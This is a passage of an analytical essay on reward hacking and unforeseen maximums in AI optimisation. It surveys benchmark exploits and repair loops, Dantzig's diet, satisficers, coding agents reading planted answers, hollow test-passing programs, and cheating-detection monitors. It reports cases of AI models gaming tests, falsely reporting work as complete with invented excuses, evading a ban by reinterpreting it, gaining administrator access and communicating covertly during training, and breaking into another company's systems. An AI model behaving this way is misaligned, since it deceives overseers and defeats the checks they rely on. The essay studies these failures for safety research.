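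Agents that could read the scoring code used this trick twice. Agents that couldn't read the code never found it in 49 attempts on the same task, although they were trying to cheat and could in principle have worked it out. But an attack that succeeds in up to 6 per cent of attempts could have gone unnoticed in a sample of that size.

### Looking for the failure first

Designers may be able to foresee the kind of failure even when they can't foresee the particular option. Yudkowsky thought of the encrypting device during a single question session, presumably because he was trying to break the proposal rather than make it work. Others can learn to do the same, and a list of past failures gives them somewhere to start.

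In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled such a list for benchmarks that test AI agents. They sorted known exploits into eight classes of flaw, such as leaving the answers where the agent can find them or letting it alter the program that grades its work. They then turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers and built an automated auditor, BenchJack, that looks for the same flaws.

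BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced exploits that scored almost perfectly on nine of them without solving a single task. Other automated audits have found widespread problems. One, mentioned in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), flagged more than a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. The designers could have foreseen these kinds of flaws but left them in.

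Wang and colleagues also had BenchJack repair the flaws it found. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. This is a success, but BenchJack searched for known classes of flaw, so the result gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones. We also can't infer from it how much the checklist helps human designers.

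Training an agent against a test can expose flaws that a checklist misses. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents another benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained this way learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. This confused the language model that judged the answers into accepting wrong ones. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped the exploit.

Zhong and colleagues automated the whole process with three AI agents. One tries to pass a test without doing the task, another repairs the test, and the third checks that honest solutions still pass. They ran this loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired tests. Its attack success rate fell from 76 per cent to zero on KernelBench, and from 39 to 17 per cent on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work. When they told it about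 exploits others had published, the rate on Terminal Bench fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) improved the method by moving the scoring to a separate environment that agents couldn't alter and running up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded when it attacked the tests before and after these changes. SETA is a large collection of automatically generated computer tasks.

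| Benchmark | Attacker can't read the scoring code | Attacker can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| SETA | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |

Honest performance fell by no more than five percentage points on any of the three benchmarks. The results in the middle column are impressive because a weaker model had prepared the tests for a stronger one. The results in the last column suggest that many bad maximums remained and had only become harder to find. An attacker that can read the scoring code can find exactly what earns a high score, and a much more capable optimiser might work that out without reading the code.

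More rounds of repair helped, but with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, attackers who could read the code succeeded 96.1 per cent of the time once the scoring was separate, 76.8 per cent after two rounds of repair and 63.1 per cent after fifteen. The conditions also favoured finding flaws, because a judge could usually tell whether an agent had cheated and a successful attack did no damage. Designers testing an objective for a machine that acts in the outside world may have neither advantage.

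## Why patches move the maximum

The usual response to an unforeseen maximum is to forbid it, as Zeng and colleagues' repair agents did round after round. Such a patch removes one high-scoring option and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. The optimiser then moves to the highest-scoring remaining option, which often scores well for the same reason.

### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig, the inventor of the simplex method, was working at the RAND Corporation when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer plan his meals. Stigler had minimised cost, but Dantzig mainly wanted to avoid hunger, so he maximised "the feeling of feeling full". He measured this as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. The diet had to be nutritious and contain fewer than 1,500 calories a day, and the computer could choose from more than 500 foods. He told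 his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the computer chose.

Anne found the first menu "a bit weird but conceivable" until Dantzig read out the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so its whole weight counted as filling. That much vinegar weighs nearly two tonnes, so the data presumably also gave it almost no calories. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

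The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Like the vinegar, they offered a lot of supposedly dry weight for few calories. This time the flaw was a missing limit on salt in the nutritional requirements. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that nobody had needed a salt limit, since most people had the sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he remembered as the origin of upper bounds in linear programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems. The cap applied only to bouillon cubes, so the total amount of salt in the diet still had no limit.

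The computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Bran is also dry and low in calories, and the model neither limited fibre nor represented its effect on digestion. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even reach the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him a couple of cupfuls instead. He added an upper limit on bran. The next menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran, apparently because their nutritional contents were similar. By then Anne had had enough, so she put him on her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

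A simplified version of the problem shows why each answer was close to the last. If calories were the only limit, each food's value would be its dry weight per calorie, and the best diet would use the whole calorie allowance on the food with the highest ratio. Banning that food moves the next one to the top of the ranking. Capping it at a small amount has nearly the same effect, because the remaining calories go to the next food. Vinegar, bouillon cubes, bran and molasses are very different foods, but they all scored well on this ratio.

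More patches might eventually have produced a sensible diet, since there were only five hundred foods to choose from. The classroom version of Stigler's problem gives edible menus when it has 37 limits on nutrients. Dantzig could also safely keep adding patches, because he and Anne saw every menu before he had eaten much of it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

When someone forbids an optimiser's first choice, it usually switches to the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. Alignment researchers call this replacement the *nearest unblocked strategy*. For example, an AI that maximises human happiness might plan to give everyone heroin. If its designers forbid heroin, a different drug with much the same effect is likely to have the next highest score.

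Three conditions make this pattern likely:

1. **The search is driven by consequences.** If an option scores well because of its results, other options with similar results will probably score well too.
2. **The domain is rich.** The forbidden option has too many close relatives for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
3. **The specification of value is incomplete.** The objective leaves out something that makes the forbidden option bad, so it doesn't penalise that option's relatives either.

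In a domain as simple as tic-tac-toe, designers can confirm that a patch is complete. If they forbid an agent to play in the centre, which lies on four winning lines, they can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to it, since each corner lies on three lines and each remaining square on two. Chess is far too rich a domain for such a check, but its rules define winning exactly, so a good chess program doesn't need an endless list of forbidden moves.

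Everyday language makes patches seem more complete than they are. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is very complicated. An instruction to make people happy "but not in a horrible way" sounds simple to a person who already knows what is horrible. An AI that had the whole concept of "horrible" would need only that instruction, but if the AI lacks it, the designers have to convey the concept piece by piece.

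People often respond to rules in the same way, by replacing a banned scheme with one that barely complies. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early computer program, did this in a war game. It swapped damaged warships with fuel ships behind the lines, which the rules allowed but players had rarely done. The organisers made such swaps slower from 1982. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

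### Filling a cauldron

Changing the objective can move the maximum, just as banning an option can. In a standard example based on the sorcerer's apprentice, a designer wants an agent to put four buckets of water in a cauldron and stop. The first objective gives a higher score for more water, counting any water connected to the water in the cauldron. Four thousand buckets score more than four, so the agent floods the workshop.

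The designer adds a rule that the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. That is enough for the job, which requires 40 kilograms of water if a bucket holds ten litres. But the rule counts only what the agent moves itself, not what its subagents move, so the agent uses its allowance to build a small machine, which builds more machines, and together the machines flood the workshop.

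The designer then tries a yes-or-no goal, which scores 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water no longer raises the score. However, the agent can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, because it might leak or someone might tip it over. Suppose that filling it and stopping has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while building many machines to keep refilling it raises the chance to 99.99 per cent. An agent that maximises its expected score will build the machines.

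The extreme plan wins by only 0.0009, so the agent would give it up if the designer deducted even 0.01 for flooding the room. It might then lock everyone out of the workshop to stop them from touching the cauldron, which carries no penalty until the designer thinks to add one.

### When good enough is not safe

Another suggestion is to stop the agent from pursuing the last fraction of a per cent. A *satisficer* accepts any option that scores above a threshold and doesn't look for the best. With a threshold of 0.999, the agent could fill the cauldron and stop, but it could also flood the workshop, because both plans pass and the threshold doesn't determine which one it chooses.

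That choice depends on the rest of the agent's design, and a single stage of optimisation can be enough to produce an extreme result. Suppose the part that proposes plans selects those that take up the least disk space. "Keep pouring" may be shorter than "pour four buckets, check the level and stop", in which case the agent floods the room even though no part of it selects for more water.

A threshold on the *expected* score also allows absurd gambles. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considered an agent that requires a plan to have an expected yield of at least nine paperclips. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it qualifies, although it will almost certainly produce none.

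Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, was more concerned that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so it usually serves the goal at least as well as a satisficer. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code could therefore meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser and leaving the difficult planning until afterwards. If it can't rewrite itself, it could build a separate maximiser.

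Another commenter on the post gave an example in which this is the only way to reach the threshold. Sally is on a game show and needs an expected prize of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse them, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

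Other commenters found ways around this. Sally could decide on a whole strategy before the toss, including refusing the nine, so she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Her objective could also ignore paperclips beyond nine, making her indifferent between nine and ten. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded objective. It would therefore be vulnerable to the same problem as the yes-or-no cauldron.

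Armstrong's argument doesn't fully support the title of his post. He shows that a satisficer can find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but not that it would prefer this to an ordinary plan that is also good enough. The danger depends on the rule the satisficer uses to choose among acceptable plans. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents are attempts to supply a safer rule. Quantilizers choose at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions, and aspiration-based agents aim for a target instead of a maximum.

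### Closing exploits during training

Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning now encounter this problem regularly. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts used it deliberately to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). Twenty ordinary training runs produced agents that relied on only two ways of scoring. The researchers then changed the reward after each run, so that later agents earned nothing for repeating an earlier agent's type of shot within two metres of that agent's usual position. Ten rounds produced ten different scoring strategies.

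The bans were imperfect. One agent had learned to shoot from two places, and about a third of its shots fell outside the two-metre circle, so its successors could still earn rewards by shooting from there. Some agents scored without shooting, and the software at first missed those strategies because it recorded only shots. But new strategies did become rarer. A longer experiment found 19 in 30 rounds, with only three in the last 11.

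Models that write programs for graphics chips have moved between exploits that are even more alike. *Kevin* (2025) reports that an early, small model often copied the reference code it was supposed to replace. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which rewrote the simple operations and left the expensive ones to the existing library. They then gave no reward to any answer that used the library's functions. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of fake, among them a custom program that does no useful work, one that multiplies everything by one, one whose output goes unused and one that never runs. A check that only looked for a custom program in the answer would accept all four.

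In another common kind of training task, an agent has to fix a bug in public software, and the real fix is already online. Alibaba's Qwen team removed the usual routes to the answer, such as links from the agent's copy of the code to the original. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents later learned to restore the links or download the code with other commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the code with a network tool, and found by manual inspection that this effectively eliminated the cheating.

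The same team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a more general defence, a monitor that penalised suspicious patterns of behaviour. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Without the monitor, the model passed the tests while using a listed shortcut in 28.57 per cent of attempts across three benchmarks. With it, the figure was 0.56 per cent, and passes without a listed shortcut rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. However, these figures came from the monitor itself, so a pass that used an unlisted shortcut would have counted as honest work. The team concluded that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve.

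OpenAI unintentionally went through a similar sequence. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in July. It revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

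Patching seems to work best when the tasks have a lot in common. When Zhong and colleagues tried published exploits on their repaired benchmarks, the success rate fell from 62 per cent to zero on KernelBench, a much larger fall than on Terminal Bench. All the KernelBench tasks they repaired use the same scoring program, so a fix for one task can protect the others. Every line of the defences in the first task's final scoring program came from work on other tasks. Terminal Bench's tasks are more varied and have different tests, so it is closer to a rich domain. Even on KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues' attackers usually succeeded if they could read the scoring code.

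### Learning from the pattern of patches

Armstrong later proposed that an AI should learn from the pattern of its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a rule each time. A better robot would work out what the rules had in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hoped that a system with enough varied patches could infer restrictions unlike any it had been given, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

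One objection is that designers wouldn't write such narrow rules. A commenter pointed out that a child scolded by a grandparent for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and that the grandparent might simply teach the child a safer way to sweep. This is a fair criticism of the vase example, but it applies less well when designers don't know the right general rule, as Dantzig didn't when he limited bouillon cubes instead of salt.

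More seriously, several general rules can fit the same patches. Learning systems tend to favour simple rules, which helps with vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than anything they meant to teach. Armstrong asked whether a system could learn enough from patches without also learning to manipulate the people who write them. And if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes, even a long list of patches would probably omit some of those values.

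In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) show how a model can use a list of patches when its reward depends only on its score. They trained a language model to write high-scoring plans in simulations of real rule systems, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, another model wrote a patch, which was added to the instructions for the next round, and any plan that broke a patch received no reward.

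Over 100 rounds, the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each of five of these simulations. The highest-scoring loopholes mostly came early. Later plans often used the same underlying trick as earlier ones, reworded to fit the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed the visible features of a plan but not the trick itself. In separate tests, making the penalties for bad outcomes 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

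In the drug patent simulation, the first patch stopped companies from obtaining several 30-month delays to a generic competitor, as the US Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. The model's training data may have described these reforms, so the similar order is weak evidence that the model found the loopholes independently.

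The patches may have started to work by the last round, when no plans passed in four of the five simulations, but that could also mean the rules had become too strict for an honest plan to pass. Language models played the part of the institutions and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure how well such plans would work in reality. It also doesn't directly test Armstrong's proposal, because the model gained nothing by working out what the patches were for. To learn from patches as he hoped, a system would need a reason to apply their purpose to cases their wording didn't cover.

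## What systems built so far have done

Researchers have recorded thousands of runs in which an AI system scored well without doing what its designers wanted. Not all of them support the argument about extremes. In some, the system pushed a quantity as far as it would go, as edge instantiation predicts. In others it found a moderate option that nobody had considered, and many were ordinary cheating.

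### Towers, empty lists and a circling boat

The first three cases in the table come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020), which collects stories from researchers who use artificial evolution. This method repeatedly copies the best-scoring candidates with random changes. The fourth case, from Clark and Amodei's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016), is a reinforcement-learning agent that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*.

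| System | Objective | Expected solution | Solution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures built from blocks | Greatest height reached by the centre of gravity | Jumping | A tall tower that never moved |
| Program for five-in-a-row on an endless board | Beating other programs | Skilful play | Moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |
| Automatic repair of a faulty sorting program | A list with nothing out of order | A sorted list | An empty list |
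| Boat-racing agent | Points for hitting targets on the course | Finishing the race | Circling in a lagoon to hit the same three targets |

The tower and the distant moves are extreme solutions that also surprised the systems' designers. The empty list is extreme in the other direction. The test never required the list to contain the original numbers, so evolution could remove them all. The boat's solution was unforeseen but harder to call extreme, since the boat kept turning in a large circle and hitting the targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

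To rule out towers in the jumping experiment, the researcher switched to measuring how high the creature's lowest block rose. Some creatures then evolved into a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled over, which swung the foot high into the air. The new maximum was a different trick that still relied on being very tall.

These are anecdotes that people remembered because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such things happen. Under the jumping experiment's first rule, towers appeared only occasionally, and other creatures actually jumped.

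### Agents with the answers in reach

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the April 2026 survey, sorts language models' exploits by what they take advantage of. A model can exaggerate surface features that tend to earn reward, such as length or flattery. It can also reach a right answer through made-up reasoning, exploit the weaknesses of whoever judges it, or tamper with the tests themselves. The survey traces all of these to scoring rules that give many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated one.

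That explanation differs from edge instantiation. When an honest solution and a fake one tie for the top score, nothing pushes the optimiser towards an extreme, and it may take whichever is easier. Coding agents usually face tests that they either pass or fail, so studies of these agents mostly measure their willingness to cheat.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured that willingness without having to judge each agent's intentions. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they added a folder containing the official solution and tests to the agent's files. Monitoring software recorded whenever an agent opened these files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

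| Model | No warning | Avoid any hack | Avoid a leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated the behaviour. Gemini opened the files more often after the general warning, and sometimes opened them even when the instructions named the folder. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers can ask an agent not to cheat but can't describe a loophole they don't know about. With the general warning, agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, usually in the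 first half of the run.

The figures in the first column probably overstate the misconduct. The folder contained a notice that the files were for checking the benchmark, but the notice didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read them, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, as a human contractor might have done.

The runs in the last column are harder to excuse. In one of them, GLM-5.2 had already run the solution and test scripts when it considered the ban on reading the folder. It reasoned that the ban covered reading the scripts but perhaps not running them. This is a small example of a nearest unblocked strategy, and the model had understood the wording of the ban.

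Rates of cheating do not carry over from one test to another. Roth and colleagues also ran all the models except Gemini on two existing benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by writing code that targets the tests. The four models did this on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. On EvilGenie, the other benchmark, they cheated at most 2 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 had accessed the planted files more than the other three, yet it cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

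### Programs that do nothing

A larger collection of exploits comes from agents told to cheat. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways to pass tests without doing the tasks properly. They began with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 of them. The final round of attacks on these tasks produced 3,632 successful exploits.

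The most common type of exploit (2,243 cases, or 62 per cent) was the *hollow implementation*, a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. In 1,071 cases the agent made up the expected output, and in 428 it replaced or altered parts of the system, such as standard programs. An exploit could belong to several types.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, classify hollow implementations, which pass tests without doing real work, as extremal Goodhart. In that form of Goodhart's law, the link between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. The label doesn't fit very well, because a pass-or-fail test has no extreme values and a hollow program scores no higher than one that does the work. Hollow implementations are better compared to cases where the objective leaves out an attribute, because the tests don't check for real work and the amount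 of it falls to zero.

Even that comparison needs care, because these agents had been told to cheat. The counts show what weak tests permit, but they are little evidence of what an agent would do without such instructions. The models also differed in how readily they complied. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163.

Counts like these also depend on someone noticing the cheating, and an agent that cheated without explaining itself would often be missed. Bercovich and colleagues asked a language model to rate how suspicious each run looked. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of honest runs, the model caught 82 per cent of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44 per cent when it saw just the actions and their results. Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller detector that caught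 83 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, for roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost, when given the agents' reasoning with most references to the instruction to cheat removed. Without any reasoning, it caught 9 per cent, and a version trained only on actions and results caught 23 per cent.

### Padding up to the limit

A legal experiment comes closer to the theory, because its objective rewarded quantities that a model could keep increasing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for sounding like a lawyer. The reward was based on the number of citations, legal terms and words, each measured by how far it exceeded the original model's average, up to a cap. It did not depend on whether the answer was right.

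Before training, the model gave a properly formatted answer to 90 per cent of 320 test questions and was right on 50 per cent of them, no better than guessing. Afterwards, it gave a properly formatted answer to only 10.9 per cent and was right on 7.2 per cent. The average length of its responses rose from 107 words to 193.

The collapse happened because most responses reached the length limit before they reached the answer. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the prompt told it to put its answer on the last line. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which was more than would fit. During training, the average response grew from 136 tokens to the full 256.

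Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this situation well. The answer and the padding shared the same 256 tokens, and only the padding counted towards the reward. Length rose to its upper limit and the answer nearly disappeared. The other rewarded features stayed much further from their limits. The average response still contained fewer than one citation, and the total reward reached about 1.7 out of the 6 that the caps allowed.

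Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, and argue that refusing to commit is the best response to a reward that doesn't penalise it. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the model learned to prefer not answering or its answers were cut off. Giving the trained model more room to write would show which, but they haven't tried it. When the model did answer, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent before training. This is weak evidence that its legal ability survived, because it rests on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller set of questions the figure fell from 54 to 20 per cent.

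The experiment is a demonstration, since nobody would expect a reward for citations, jargon and length to produce good legal advice. But it does show a real training process pushing one rewarded quantity to its limit and so worsening something the reward left out.

### Work that only looks finished

Outside experiments, people usually complain about more mundane failures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that, in one researcher's experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left out the hard parts of long, difficult tasks, declared the work complete and played down its problems.

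In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described the old code as a deliberate feature for compatibility. When the author asked directly, it admitted that it had not made the conversion.

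The author tried to patch this behaviour. A checklist helped a little, but the model skipped steps. The author then required the model to print a sentence confirming that it had completed the checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes printed the sentence when this wasn't true. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, the first model cited time constraints that didn't exist. When it was given a budget, it used that as an excuse too. The final arrangement mostly worked, but it made everything slower.

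Outright cheating was most common on very hard tasks that were difficult to grade with a program, especially when a shortcut resembled something the model had a good reason to do. For example, building a cyberattack can require simulating parts of the target while working on others, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes. On some sets of tasks with these features, the author saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

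In Anthropic's own tests, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also cheated on impossible tasks after being clearly told not to. Redwood Research cites a rate of about 20 per cent. Roth and colleagues found far higher rates on ImpossibleBench, but they tested different models and probably used different instructions.

None of this is extreme or hard to foresee. The author thinks that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded the appearance of success and produced a muddle of habits rather than a coherent goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is one person's experience of unusually demanding work, and the author admits that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. The author gives a 70 per cent chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expects it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

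### Runaway maximisation

The cases so far involve systems that raised their score. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked whether language models would go to extremes when extremes earned them *less*. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks:

- keep one level near a target despite random fluctuations
- keep two independent levels near their targets
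- harvest a resource without stopping it from growing back
- divide a limited harvest between two goods, each with diminishing returns

Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, the model received its reward as text. The reward fell if a level overshot its target or the harvest became unbalanced.

Both models largely succeeded in controlling a single level. They managed the resource only moderately well, as one hoarded it and the other harvested too greedily, but neither exhausted it. The runaways occurred in the other two tasks. In one attempt to control two levels, GPT-4o mini had let the second level rise 287 units above its target by step 28. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and so on with a few interruptions, until by step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and the level was nearly 11,000 above its target.

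Claude 3.5 Haiku began one harvesting attempt with fairly balanced choices, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first good at every step in the published excerpt. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. Concentrating on one good was a mistake. If the value of each good were the square root of its quantity, for example, the final amounts would be worth about 45.2, while an equal split of the same total would be worth 49.6.

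An explicit hint to keep the goods balanced helped considerably but didn't always work. In one attempt with the hint, GPT-4o mini abandoned the first good after five steps. Once a model had begun to run away, it usually didn't recover. Other attempts went well to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often each kind of failure occurred.

These behaviours don't demonstrate edge instantiation, although they resemble the paperclip maximisers of thought experiments. An optimiser goes to an extreme because the extreme scores highest, but these models went to an extreme that lowered their reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that training may have taught the models that more is usually better, or that the models may have started to copy their own recent actions. The second explanation fits GPT-4o mini's additions, which rose by five each time, a pattern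 that a text predictor would naturally continue.

The experiment still shows that a moderate target does not guarantee moderate behaviour, since the reward peaked at a sensible value and the models ended up far from it. Larger and newer models might not make this mistake. A follow-up proposal, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, describes ways to investigate when and why models collapse into pursuing a single goal without limit.

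### Gaps in the record

Most of these studies were not designed to find an unforeseen maximum. Roth and colleagues' software can detect only the two shortcuts they planted, and Sahoo and Shenk chose a reward with an obvious flaw. Terminal Wrench let agents search freely for exploits that the test writers had missed, but the agents had been told to look for exploits.

Some real incidents come closer. Roth and colleagues cite reports that models have exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to complete tasks in unintended ways. One concerns OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation in July 2026. A designer who expected the models to work on the test itself could easily have overlooked that option. Still, breaking into another company's systems is hard to describe as taking some quantity to its limit.

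Good experiments on extremes are even rarer, because many of the objectives have a maximum score. An agent that has passed every test, for example, gains nothing from going further. Among the language-model experiments above, only the legal one kept raising the score as the model used more of a resource, up to a limit of 256 tokens of text. In the older cases, the towers and distant moves existed only inside a simulation or a game.

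None of these systems took anything in the outside world to a physical limit. This is weak evidence against the theory, which predicts such outcomes mainly for far more capable systems, but it also means the record can't confirm that part of the theory. We also have no reliable figure for how often agents cheat in everyday use, because the measured rates come from tests with planted answers, impossible tasks or deliberate attacks.

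### Incoherent errors

Another reading of the record is that today's models fail mostly because they are erratic, rather than because they consistently pursue a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same questions many times and comparing their mistakes. The research came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

Hägele and colleagues divide error into *bias* and *variance*. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

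Researchers measured how much of the error in responses from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family came from variance. They tested the models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, in most cases collecting at least 30 responses to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

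The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions became slightly less consistent, if they changed at all. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate an optimiser taking steps towards the minimum of a simple function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the minimum before they could reach it reliably.

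Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM objected in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model that rarely makes mistakes could score close to 1, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A superintelligence could therefore be "incoherent" in this sense and still be very good at achieving its goals. RobertM also pointed out that larger models in the Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors than smaller ones on four of the five groups of questions.

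Two of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post. They accepted that the word "incoherence" had misled people and that parts of the accompanying blog post were overstated, and they revised the wording. One of them defended the main finding, arguing that a powerful model whose remaining errors are mostly variance is safer than one whose errors are mostly bias, because its unintended goals won't stay the same from one run to the next. The same co-author also argued that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three tests of scale. But one of those tests used the imitation optimiser and the other surveyed people's opinions, so neither provides much evidence about large language models.

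The result about longer reasoning has been more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests the questions may be the cause. If a question has only one or two answers that can be defended briefly, but several that can be defended at length, long responses will vary more whichever model writes them. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

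Erratic behaviour could protect people from some extreme outcomes, since an erratic agent is likely to fail at a plan with hundreds of steps. That protection may not last, because developers are working hard to make agents reliable over long tasks. Averaging many attempts also makes agents less erratic, although an agent can't do this when its actions are irreversible.

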